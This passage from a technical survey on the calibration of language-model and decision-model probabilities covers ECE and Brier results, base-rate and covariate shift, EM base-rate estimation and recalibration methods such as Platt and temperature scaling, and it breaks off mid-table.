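A model can have a low ECE and still predict poorly whether its answers are right. On GPQA, the smaller CALIBER model was right 38.2% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.246 (lower is better). A constant forecast of 0.382 would have scored 0.236, although nobody would know that figure before the test. The larger model scored 0.205, better than the 0.244 for a constant forecast of its own accuracy. On SimpleQA, both models were right only about 5% of the time, and the smaller one's ECE of 0.296 means that its average confidence was still around 35%. Training on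 mathematics taught it to lower its confidence on unfamiliar questions, but not nearly enough.

### Frontier models in 2026

Even the strongest models have been badly overconfident on very hard questions. Published results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, include a calibration error based on the model's stated confidence. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), a corrected edition, reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 40% and a calibration error of 56 percentage points on the original questions, which suggests that it stated near certainty about most of its answers. With corrected questions and answers, the error fell to 49 points. On the revised questions alone, it fell from 74 to 45, so faulty questions and answer keys accounted for part of the apparent overconfidence.

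Later results on unsolved problems are similar. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model greatly overestimated its chances of resolving them, but its confidence still helped to rank them by how promising they were.

Routine decisions give a better picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, gave models the same 78,362 questions from 87 tasks, including classification, moderation, coding and forecasting. They used the Brier score for several options, which runs from 0 to 2. On this scale, a model that always claimed certainty would score 0 when right and 2 when wrong, or twice its error rate on average. Comparing that figure with the actual score shows how much the model's probabilities helped. (The comparison is approximate, since a few tasks use the spread of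 human answers instead of one right answer.)

| Model | Probability used | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Stated | 81.1% | 0.232 | 0.378 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated | 80.1% | 0.282 | 0.398 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stated | 71.2% | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Jev 1.13 | Returned directly | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.548 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Token | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.522 |
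| Qwen3.8-27B | Token | 70.2% | 0.391 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | Token | 75.6% | 0.430 | 0.488 |

Claude Opus 5.5's score is 39% better with its stated probabilities than it would be if the model gave every answer a probability of 1. The improvement is 36% for Jev and only 9% for Gemma-4-31B. Gemma assigned a probability of at least 0.999 to its chosen option on 87% of questions, so many of its wrong answers must have had probabilities close to 1.

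Reasoning can improve a model's accuracy but harm its calibration. Allowing Qwen3.8-27B up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but raised its average confidence from 81.4% to 97.4%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 11 points to 22. A long chain of reasoning tends to end at one answer, and the token probability measured afterward mostly reflects which answer that was. Claude Opus 5.5 also reasons before answering and had the best Brier score of all, so reasoning doesn't always do this much harm.

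### The conflicting evidence on typed decision models

Typed decision models such as Jev are meant to do better because, their developers say, they are trained partly for calibration. Tang and Zheng conclude from their audit of 28 papers that Jev's probabilities often rank cases usefully but that their calibration is inconsistent across workloads. In a study of social-science texts, Jev was better calibrated than most language models asked to state their confidence, but worse than the best three. On one task about empathy, it was highly confident but barely beat the base rate. In another study, its confidence averaged 0.778 when it chose the wrong software tool.

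Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets and describe its probabilities on multiple-choice questions as well calibrated. *General Decision Models* (2026), which used 36 datasets, also reports a fairly low ECE for Jev of 0.053, compared with 0.078 for the language model GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.253 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. *TypedBench*, however, found Jev underconfident on every question in its main calibration test. Brom reports both this result and that of Deußer and colleagues but doesn't resolve the difference. A change of version can't explain it, because Deußer and colleagues and *TypedBench* both tested Jev 1.13, as did every paper in the audit that named a version.

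Much of the variation in Jev's calibration is explained by the type of question. Deußer and colleagues' favourable result, an ECE of 0.028, covers 22 datasets in which Jev picked one option from a list. On eight datasets of single yes-or-no questions, Jev was slightly underconfident about "yes", giving it an average probability of 0.465 when the true share was 0.518. When one request contained many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment expressed each of 28 emotions, the average probability of "yes" was 0.209 and the true share was 0.041. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that only one or two emotions usually apply. The ECE for these multi-question requests was 0.168, six times as high as for the choice questions.

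The ECE of 0.028 for choices from a list is for the pooled answers, 63% of which came from three large datasets. The median across datasets was also 0.028, but the unweighted mean was 0.061, and individual datasets ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for identifying emotions in short messages. Calibration was worst on the datasets where accuracy was lowest. Averaged over all 33 datasets with choice or yes-or-no questions, ECE was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Jev therefore has no general advantage in calibration over a good language model whose option probabilities are available.

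Some of the disagreement also comes from different standards. Deußer and colleagues judge the size of the error, while *TypedBench* compares it with the error a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, so a small error can pass the first test and fail the second. On 25,000 film reviews, Jev's ECE was 0.019, which would make little difference to most programs, but chance alone would produce less than about 0.003 in a sample that large.

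Unlike either of those points, label quality might explain why Jev was mostly overconfident in one study and underconfident in the other. *TypedBench* generates its texts from templates and computes the right answers from stated rules, so its labels contain almost no errors. Public datasets contain many errors, and the emotion dataset's labels came from hashtags. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of its answers on yes-or-no questions and is right 97% of the time, making it slightly underconfident. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy falls to 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.876, and it looks overconfident by more than seven points. Label errors probably don't explain all the overconfidence, since Jev also had a high ECE on logical inference in African languages, where its accuracy was low.

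Familiarity with the test may instead improve a model's measured calibration, because a model that has memorised answers can be both confident and right, but this doesn't help on new questions. Deußer and colleagues found Jev suspiciously accurate on calculation questions from MMLU, a widely published exam benchmark, and consider exposure during training the most plausible explanation. *TypedBench* avoids this problem by generating new items, but its templated texts are less like real messages.

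The form of the request also matters. Deußer and colleagues used one fixed wording per dataset, while *TypedBench* found that rewording a single rule could change Jev's accuracy by 24 percentage points. Tang and Zheng describe a simulation of population responses in which asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, then rescaling the answers to sum to one, gave much better calibrated probabilities than asking it to choose among the same options.

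## Why calibration depends on the data, and what a changed base rate does

The same version of Jev was well calibrated on some datasets and badly calibrated on others. This is partly because a calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the population changes, even if it gives every input the same probability as before. The size of the error and whether it can be corrected without new labels depend on what changed.

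### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the input, which in the refund workflow is the whole state (the message, the order record and the policy text), and let y be the right answer. The joint probability P(x, y) describes how often each input occurs with each answer. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The kind of distribution shift depends on which of four quantities change between the calibration data and the data in use. P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is the chance of an answer given the full input. P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs among cases with the same answer.

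| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | P(y \| x) | The shop launches an app and messages get shorter, but any given message is as likely to be a refund request as before |
| Base-rate | P(y) | P(x \| y) | After the holidays, refund requests rise from 20% to 40% of messages, but requests and other messages each read as they always have |
| Concept | P(y \| x) | Often P(x) | Employees begin to reject opened boxes under the same policy text, so the same claim has a different right answer |

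A base-rate shift also changes P(y | x) for ambiguous messages, but by a predictable amount, while a concept shift can change it in any way. Real shifts are often mixtures. For example, a faulty batch of kettles would raise the share of refund requests and make more of those requests about kettles.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the input contains. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. If the state includes the new policy, the input has changed and the policy component can take this into account. If somebody forgets to update the policy text, the same state now has a different right answer, and no model given only the state could detect the change.

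The right answer can also depend on who decides it. Suppose 60% of the shop's employees would read a certain message as a refund request. If the majority decides, the right answer is always yes, but if one employee picked at random decides, it is yes only 60% of the time. A component calibrated on majority votes would be overconfident in the second case. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this effect on sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each. For all six combinations of language model and dataset, temperature scaling (a simple recalibration method) matched the spread of human judgments less well when it was fitted to single labels than when it was fitted to the spread itself.

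### Exact and merely calibrated probabilities

Let f(x) be the probability that a model gives to "yes" for the input x, and let η(x) be the true probability, P(y = 1 | x). The model is *exact* if f(x) = η(x) for every input. Calibration requires only that, for each p, η(x) averages p over the inputs where f(x) = p.

Covariate shift leaves η(x) alone and changes the mix of inputs. In the new population,

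P_new(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = the average of η(x) over the new cases with f(x) = p.

If the model is exact, η(x) equals p in all these cases, so the average is p under any mix and the model stays calibrated. If the model is calibrated but not exact, some of the values lie above p and others below it. They averaged p in the old mix, but a new mix weights them differently, so their average may no longer be p.

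Suppose the request component answers "yes" with a probability of 0.7 to messages from two groups of customers. It is right about 90% of these messages from regular customers and 50% of those from first-time customers. If both groups send equally many, it is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, so it is calibrated. An advertising campaign then brings in new customers, and regular customers send only 20% of these messages. The component is now right

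0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

of the time. It has become overconfident by 12 percentage points, although it is right as often as before within each group. An exact component would have returned 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, and both figures would still be correct.

Only an exact model, one with f(x) = η(x) for every input x, stays calibrated under every covariate shift. A shift could produce a population that consists of any single input x, repeated many times. The share of yes answers would then be η(x), so the model would be calibrated only if f(x) = η(x). The shop doesn't need an exact model if it knows which groups may grow or shrink. If the component is calibrated within each group, it stays calibrated when the groups' proportions change, as long as the mix of inputs within each group stays the same. This is a practical reason to test calibration on subgroups. Exactness is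 nearly impossible to test, because most long inputs occur only once.

A model's probabilities can also be exact only relative to the input it receives. Suppose the state doesn't show whether a customer is new, and new and existing customers write identical messages. The true chance given the state is then 0.7 before the campaign and 0.58 after it, so a component that was exact before the campaign becomes wrong. Adding the customer's order history to the state would let the component distinguish the two groups.

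### How a changed base rate moves the probabilities

Exactness doesn't protect a model from a base-rate shift, but a simple formula can correct the error. It uses odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. If π is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)].

A base-rate shift leaves the last factor unchanged. When the base rate moves from π to π′, every case's odds therefore change by the same factor:

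new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose the request component is calibrated on data in which half the messages ask for a refund, but at the shop only one in ten does. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The base rate's odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so we multiply the component's odds by 1/9. The new odds are 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31.

Counting messages gives the same result. In the calibration data, the component gave 0.8 to 100 of 500 refund requests and 25 of 500 other messages, so 80% of the messages given 0.8 were refund requests. At the shop, 100 of 1,000 messages are refund requests. The component still gives 0.8 to a fifth of the refund requests and a twentieth of the other messages, or 20 of the 100 and 45 of the 900. Only 20 of those 65 messages, or 31%, are refund requests.

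| Probability at a base rate of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability at a base rate of 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

This correction restores calibration for any yes-or-no model that was calibrated before the shift, even if the model is not exact, provided that the shift is purely a base-rate shift and the user knows the old and new base rates.

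With several options, the correction multiplies each probability by its option's new base rate divided by the old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a router gives a ticket probabilities of 0.70 for the billing team, 0.20 for technical and 0.10 for accounts, and the three teams had equal shares of the tickets in its calibration data. During an outage, 80% of tickets are technical and 10% belong to each of the other teams. The corrected probabilities are 0.29, 0.67 and 0.04, so the most likely team changes from billing to technical. The correction works only if the whole list of probabilities is calibrated, because the rescaling uses every entry.

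A change in the share of yes answers doesn't prove that a base-rate shift has happened. In the example of the two customer groups, the advertising campaign lowered the share of refund requests among the affected messages from 70% to 58%. An exact component's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would still be right, but the odds formula would wrongly lower them to 0.84 and 0.37.

How the answer comes about helps distinguish a base-rate shift from a covariate shift. A customer decides to ask for a refund before writing the message, so more customers may want refunds without any change in how they ask, which fits a base-rate shift. Whether a claim meets the policy follows from the facts of the claim, so a change in the claims customers make is closer to a covariate shift.

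### Can one model be calibrated for every user?

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that a general model cannot be calibrated for everyone. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives the same email the same probability at both, so it may be calibrated for one company but not the other, even if it is well calibrated on TypeSafe's own data.

Under a covariate shift, the two companies receive different mixes of email, but any given email is equally likely to be spam at both. For example, one company may receive more newsletters and fewer invoices. An exact model would be calibrated at both companies while giving the same email the same probability, so the argument doesn't rule out a universally calibrated model in this case. But nobody has shown that Jev is exact, so results on TypeSafe's data can't establish that it is calibrated elsewhere.

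Suppose spam looks the same at two companies, and so does legitimate mail, but the base rate of spam is 50% at one and 10% at the other. Among emails to which a model assigns a probability of 0.8, the odds of spam are then nine times as high at the first company as at the second. Calibration requires those odds to be 4 to 1, which can't be true at both companies. The same reasoning applies to every probability except 0 and 1, so a model that sees only the email, however it is trained, can be calibrated at both companies only if it is always certain and always right.

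The argument assumes that both companies send the same input. A company could add its base rate to the state, for example by writing that one email in ten is spam, and a good model could then return different probabilities. But the model has to use that information correctly. Molas links to posts in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads, even though the question made the true chance clear. A few posts about one odd question are weak evidence, but they are a reason to test this approach before relying on it. Code could apply the odds formula instead, but it would need the base rate that Jev's probabilities correspond to as well as the company's own, and TypeSafe hasn't published its training data.

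Molas's own remedy is to recalibrate locally. He suggests that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough for Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The base-rate correction is the special case in which b = 1 and a is the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds. When the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a is −2.2. If the company estimates a from local labels, it doesn't need to know either base rate. The resulting probabilities are calibrated for that company's mail until the mail changes again.

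Molas also cites an experiment in which Jev's yes-or-no questions gave better-calibrated probabilities than its choice questions on the same problem. Both types of question used the same data, so this is a different fault from the one his main argument describes.

### Estimating a new base rate without labels

If the shop doesn't know its new base rate, it may be able to estimate it from unlabelled messages. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, use a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that improves a guess by repeating two steps:

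1. Correct every probability with the odds formula, using the current guess of the new base rate.
2. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the next guess.

Suppose a component estimates the probability that a message is a refund request, and it is calibrated at a base rate of 0.5. It gives 0.8 to 80% of refund requests and 20% of other messages, and 0.2 to the rest. The base rate then falls to 0.1. Of 1,000 new messages, 260 receive 0.8 (80 requests and 180 others) and 740 receive 0.2. The shop has no labels, so it sees only the probabilities.

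The probabilities average 0.356, which becomes the first estimate of the base rate. Correcting for it lowers 0.8 to 0.69 and 0.2 to 0.12, and the average falls to 0.269. This average becomes the next estimate, and the process repeats. The next two rounds give 0.217 and 0.185, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.10. The method works because, at a base rate of π, a share 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) of messages receives a probability of 0.8, and this share equals the observed 26% only when π = 0.1. The uncorrected average of 0.356 would have overstated the number of refund requests more than threefold.

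The estimate requires a model that separates the answers to some extent. If the model gave 0.5 to every message, each corrected probability would equal the current guess, and the estimate would never move. The probabilities should also be calibrated on the old data, although the estimate can still be useful when they are not. In a simulation with 150 classes, Iqbal and colleagues measured the distance between the estimated and true class shares as half the sum of the absolute differences. The distance was 0.355 without any estimation. EM reduced it to 0.069 with calibrated probabilities and to 0.093 with strongly underconfident ones.

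A more serious problem arises when the inputs typical of each answer change. Suppose the base rate is still 0.5, but a new contact form adds the heading "Returns and refunds" to every message, and half the messages that don't ask for a refund now receive 0.8. This brings the share of all messages that receive 0.8 to 65%, so EM estimates that the base rate has risen to 0.75 and raises 0.8 to 0.92. Only 62% of these messages ask for a refund, so the correction makes the overconfidence worse. The error can't be detected from the unlabelled probabilities, because a base rate of 0.75 fits them perfectly.

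EM also can't raise a probability of zero, since zero times any factor is still zero. Jev gave the right answer a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of the test examples in Iqbal and colleagues' datasets.

### An experiment with changed base rates

Iqbal and colleagues tested three typed decision models (Jev and the open models Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B) and the ordinary language models from which the open ones were made. They also trained two classifiers on each task, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model and a simpler model that uses word frequencies.

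Iqbal and colleagues created base-rate shifts by resampling. For each shift, they drew new class frequencies at random around those of the training data, then drew test examples with replacement to match. The examples kept their texts, labels and saved probabilities, so only the base rates changed. A parameter α set the strength of the shift. At α = 1, which they call moderate, most of the examples in a three-class task often fell in one class. The shift was stronger at α = 0.1. They drew 200 sets of frequencies at each strength.

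Resampling raises ECE by up to 0.014 here, even if the frequencies stay the same. The growth figures below are therefore relative to resampled data with the original frequencies.

| Dataset | Classes | Jev's ECE without shift | Growth, moderate shift | Growth, strong shift | DeBERTa's growth, strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 0.007 | +0.001 | +0.005 | +0.002 |
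| HWU64 (home-assistant requests) | 64 | 0.036 | +0.002 | +0.015 | +0.010 |
| FPB (financial news sentiment) | 3 | 0.095 | +0.002 | +0.008 | +0.001 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.279 | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.007 |
| TREC-6 (types of question) | 6 | 0.042 | +0.014 | +0.024 | +0.004 |

On average, a moderate shift added little to Jev's existing error. Under strong shift, Jev's ECE grew more than DeBERTa's on every dataset. But training on the task did not consistently protect a model, since the word-frequency classifier's ECE grew more than Jev's on CLINC150 and HateXplain. Repeated runs of Jev on the same examples gave ECEs that differed by up to 0.012, so Iqbal and colleagues treat differences of about 0.01 as weak evidence.

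These figures are small compared with the gap between a probability of 0.8 and the correct 0.31, for two reasons. First, many of Jev's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where the base rate matters least. Second, Iqbal and colleagues used top-label ECE, in which errors on different answers can offset each other. A base-rate shift produces such errors because it makes a model overconfident about answers that have become rarer and underconfident about answers that have become more common.

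After the shift in the EM example, the component answers "yes" 260 times with a confidence of 0.8 and is right only 80 times. It answers "no" 740 times, also with a confidence of 0.8, and is right 720 times. Overall it is right 800 times out of 1,000, which matches its confidence, so top-label ECE is still zero even though fewer than a third of the "yes" answers are right. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate calibration for each class.

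Averaging over 200 shifts also hides how much the error rate can rise under a single shift. For each model, the researchers chose a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of the unshifted development examples. Under moderate shift, the error rate among Jev's accepted answers on HateXplain changed by less than one percentage point on average, but in the worst draw it rose by 22 points. An organization using the model faces one shift at a time, and that shift may be much worse than the average.

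The next table shows Jev's ECE under moderate shift after several corrections. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. The researchers fitted that number on labelled, unshifted data. The combined method also adjusts each option separately before applying EM.

| Dataset | No correction | EM | Temperature scaling | Combined method | True new base rates |
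|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| HWU64 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| FPB | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| HateXplain | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.183 |
| TREC-6 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

EM helped most on FPB and HateXplain, where Jev was least calibrated to begin with. In the planned tests, EM's benefit was statistically significant only on these two datasets. Labelled examples helped far more than EM. On HateXplain, even a correction with the true new base rates left an ECE of 0.183, because the shift didn't cause most of Jev's error there. The combined method reduced the ECE to 0.071 but needed about 1,900 labelled examples.

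EM requires an old base rate, and Jev has none for these tasks because it was not trained on them. Iqbal and colleagues instead used its average probabilities on unlabelled development data. On FPB, this average put the share of neutral news at 41%, while the true share was 59.5%. Starting from the true share nevertheless made the correction much worse, raising Jev's ECE from 0.107 to 0.172. Jev underestimates neutral news even without a shift, and when EM starts from the true shares, it treats this bias as a change in the base rate. Starting from Jev's average leaves that bias in place and corrects only for the change in the base rate.

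These results probably overstate how well EM works, because the resampling did not change what the texts in each class were like. Real shifts can also resemble the contact-form example.

### Overstated frequencies in crash reports

A general model's probabilities can differ from local frequencies, as the crash-report study mentioned earlier shows. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, had Jev answer 16 yes-or-no questions about Texas police reports, such as whether a driver was tired or using a phone. Three trained coders answered some of these questions for 400 reports. They answered yes in 2.7% of the 2,416 usable judgments, weighted to represent a random sample of 150,000 reports, while Jev's average probability was 4.8%. A safety office that added up the probabilities to count such crashes would count far too many. Tang and Zheng describe such counting as using a model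 as a measurement instrument, and note that high overall accuracy isn't enough for it.

The study did not compare two populations, so it can't show that a base-rate shift caused the excess. If different base rates were the only problem, all of Jev's odds would be wrong by the same factor, and the Platt formula would fit with b = 1. Rafe and Das instead estimated a = −0.82 and b = 1.63. On that curve, stated probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95 correspond to actual frequencies of about 0.01, 0.31 and 0.98. Jev's low probabilities were much too high and its highest ones slightly too low, and changing the base rate alone could not have corrected both.

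Rounding contributed to the excess, because Jev's probabilities in this study never fell below 0.01. (The zeros that Iqbal and colleagues found came from choice questions.) Only about 0.2% of reports mentioned a pregnancy, but Jev's average probability for that question had to be at least 1%, so it could not be calibrated there however well it ranked the reports. Across all 16 questions, the 0.01 minimum can explain at most 1 of the 2.1 percentage points of excess.

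Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling on half of the reports and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 50 different splits. This local recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Fitting each question separately was possible for the 11 questions with at least 20 yes answers, and it improved calibration on 10 of them. These questions had only 120 to 206 labels each, which supports Molas's estimate that a few hundred examples can be enough.

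That number would have been far too small with random sampling. For each report, the coders labelled every question to which Jev had given a probability of at least 0.05 and only three of the others, so the sample contained many more yes answers than a random one would. If the answer to a question is yes in 1% of reports, a random sample would need about 2,000 labels for that question to include 20 yes answers.

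Existing records are not always a good substitute for new labels. For drug involvement, Jev's agreement with the human coders was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Its agreement with the official database was only 0.48, largely because the database often omits factors that the officer describes in the report. A base rate taken from those records would be too low, and adjusting Jev's probabilities to match it would introduce a new error.

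## Changes of wording, noise, language and domain

After someone calibrates a model, its inputs can change as well as the base rates. A shop's customers may type in capitals, write in another language or ask about something new, and the shop may reword the questions it puts to the model. Several groups have measured how such changes affect calibration and whether a correction fitted beforehand still helps.

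### Early results

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods for classifiers on shifted data and on inputs unlike the training data. They believed this was the first large, rigorous comparison of such methods under distribution shift. In a post of the same title, Google Research gives blurred camera lenses and ageing sensors as everyday causes of shift. It also mentions models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose accuracy varied greatly at hospitals that had not supplied training data.

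Ovadia and colleagues found that corrections fitted after training fell short under shift, while some methods that average the predictions of several models did surprisingly well. Averaging likely helps because separately trained models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so it lowers confidence where it should be lower.

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested two early pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and commonsense reasoning. For each task, they used both the kind of data the model was trained on and harder data from another source. The models were well calibrated on the familiar data. On the harder data, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baselines.

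The best remedy also depended on the data. Temperature scaling reduced the error further on familiar data, while label smoothing helped on unfamiliar data. Label smoothing trains a model towards a probability of, say, 0.9 for the labelled answer instead of 1, which makes the model less confident on all data. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021) found the same pattern on a wider range of tasks, and larger models tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data.

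Models are not always well calibrated on familiar data, however. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science exam questions and measured its ECE during training. The ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. A pretrained model may therefore start out well calibrated on a task and become less so if it is trained on that task too much.

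### Four ways to correct a probability

Temperature scaling divides the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) by a number T. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The most likely option never changes, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, T = 2 lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.75, because the odds fall from 9 to 3. With more options, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, T = 2 lowers a top probability of 0.70 to 0.52 when the other options have 0.20 and 0.10, but to 0.60 when they have 0.30 and 0.

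For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling that multiplies the log-odds by 1/T without adding a constant, so it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. It could not have corrected Jev's probabilities in the crash-report study, where a stated 0.50 corresponded to an actual frequency of about 0.31. Platt scaling can make that correction because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

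A histogram map sorts labelled answers into groups by confidence and replaces each confidence with its group's accuracy. The earlier change of the shop's 0.95 to 0.92 is an example. Isotonic regression also replaces confidence with observed accuracy, but it merges neighbouring groups until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If 20 answers at 0.7 are right 80% of the time and 20 answers at 0.8 are right 70% of the time, it gives all 40 a confidence of 0.75.

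Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared these methods on Laya, the decision model with public weights. Their 1,065 questions covered support tickets, hardware faults and customer sentiment. They split the questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a separate correction for each group, and tested each correction on answers left out of the fitting. The ECE figures below are averages over the four groups.

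| Method | What it fits | Labels per group to cut ECE by 35% | ECE with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 0.143 |
| Temperature scaling | One number | 10 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | 20 | 0.046 |
| Histogram map | The accuracy of up to eight confidence groups | 40 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | A rising series of steps | 80 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels because it estimates only one number, but it soon stops improving as labels are added. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels per group. Flexible methods can also fit chance patterns. Isotonic regression and the histogram map both had an ECE of zero on the answers used to fit them, but this does not measure calibration on new answers. In a group of 25 answers, isotonic regression turned every confidence into exactly 0 or 1, and software acting on these values would treat them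 as certainties.

Khan and Misri's figures may not hold for other questions, since a language model wrote and labelled all of theirs. A second model agreed with at least 94% of the labels in each set, and leaving out the disputed answers barely changed the results.

### Why a correction belongs to its data

All four methods estimate how often a model is right when it reports a given confidence. The relation between confidence and accuracy depends on the questions as well as the model, and it can vary a lot within one model. In Khan and Misri's data, Laya's average confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy was 72.2% on questions with twelve options, compared with 0.633 and 68.7% on questions with three to five options.

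The best-fitting temperature for the twelve-option probabilities was well above 1 (4.20 on the main estimate, though this depends heavily on how probabilities rounded to zero are treated). For the other group, which was underconfident and much larger, it was 0.75. A single temperature fitted to all the questions was 2.43. Applying it made the underconfident group even less confident and raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, even though the test questions came from the pool used to fit it.

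Laya also comes with its own temperatures, fitted on other data. For questions with eleven or more options, the stored temperature is about 0.1, which the software raises to 0.5. A temperature of 0.5 still makes the probabilities more extreme, and this is the one large group where they were already far too extreme.

To test how well a correction carries over, Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and applied them to the remaining one. Average ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when the fitting data included every set. The correction raised ECE on two sets, from 0.058 to 0.092 on questions in twelve languages and from 0.143 to 0.156 on questions about urgency. Across 33 versions of the model, separate temperatures for each group helped 31 when the fitting data included every set, but only 21 when one set was missing.

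Their review includes two worse calibration failures. In a study by Teke, temperature scaling reduced a Turkish decision model's calibration error on development data but raised it from 0.027 to 0.045 on new support questions. In a study by Santillana, a model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data changed over time.

### Capitals, typing errors and missing facts

Changing how a text looks can change a model's calibration even when the meaning stays the same. Khan and Misri altered four of their question sets in six ways, including adding typing errors, removing punctuation and cutting each text in half. Converting the text to upper case had the worst effect, lowering Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raising its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260.

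A histogram map fitted on the original text reduced the ECE on the upper-case text to 0.169, while one fitted on the upper-case text reduced it to 0.116. The first map thus achieved 63% of the improvement possible with new labels. This is useful if nobody has labelled any upper-case messages, but it only returns Laya to its uncorrected error on ordinary text.

The old map, fitted on ordinary text, helped less with Maya-v1, a version of Laya that Khan and Misri had trained further on similar questions. Maya-v1 was nearly calibrated on ordinary text, but upper case raised its ECE from 0.056 to 0.202. The old map lowered this to 0.160 and a new map lowered it to 0.091, so the old map achieved only 38% of the new map's reduction. This is probably because the old map had little to correct in the ordinary text it was fitted on.

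Noise affects some models more than others. In *TypedBench*, converting text to upper case lowered Laya's accuracy in choosing the right support queue by 30.5 percentage points. Jev lost at most 6 points from any of six changes, including typing errors and letters swapped for Cyrillic look-alikes. These drops in accuracy don't by themselves show worse calibration, because a model whose confidence fell by as much would remain calibrated on average.

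Removing a fact may be more dangerous than making the text harder to read. One *TypedBench* question is about a ticket's priority, which depends partly on the customer's tier. When *TypedBench* deleted the tier from the ticket, two priority levels fitted the text equally well, so a calibrated model should have divided its probability between them. Jev still gave its top level an average probability of 0.89. The same could happen at the shop if an order record arrived without its purchase date. A correction based on complete records would be unlikely to fix this.

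### New languages and new tasks

Labels are often scarce, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) fits corrections without them. The model answers each question twice, and isotonic regression maps the token probability of the first answer to how often the second agrees with it. If the second answer agrees on 70 of 100 questions where the first had a token probability of about 0.95, the map replaces 0.95 with 0.70. After fitting, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

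A single agreement or disagreement is little evidence about a question, but averaging over many questions estimates how consistently the model answers at that token probability. Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions from the same source, the corrected number becomes calibrated for agreement. It is calibrated for correctness only if agreement and correctness are about equally frequent at each of its values, which depends on the model and the task.

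They also tested a version that learns its own score by training a small statistical model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state. It then applies isotonic regression to the prediction. The tests covered nine reasoning models on mathematics and six of these on factual questions. The table gives average ECE for corrections fitted on questions from the same dataset as the test and for corrections fitted on different data.

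| Confidence used | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Maths, other languages | Factual, same dataset | Factual, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
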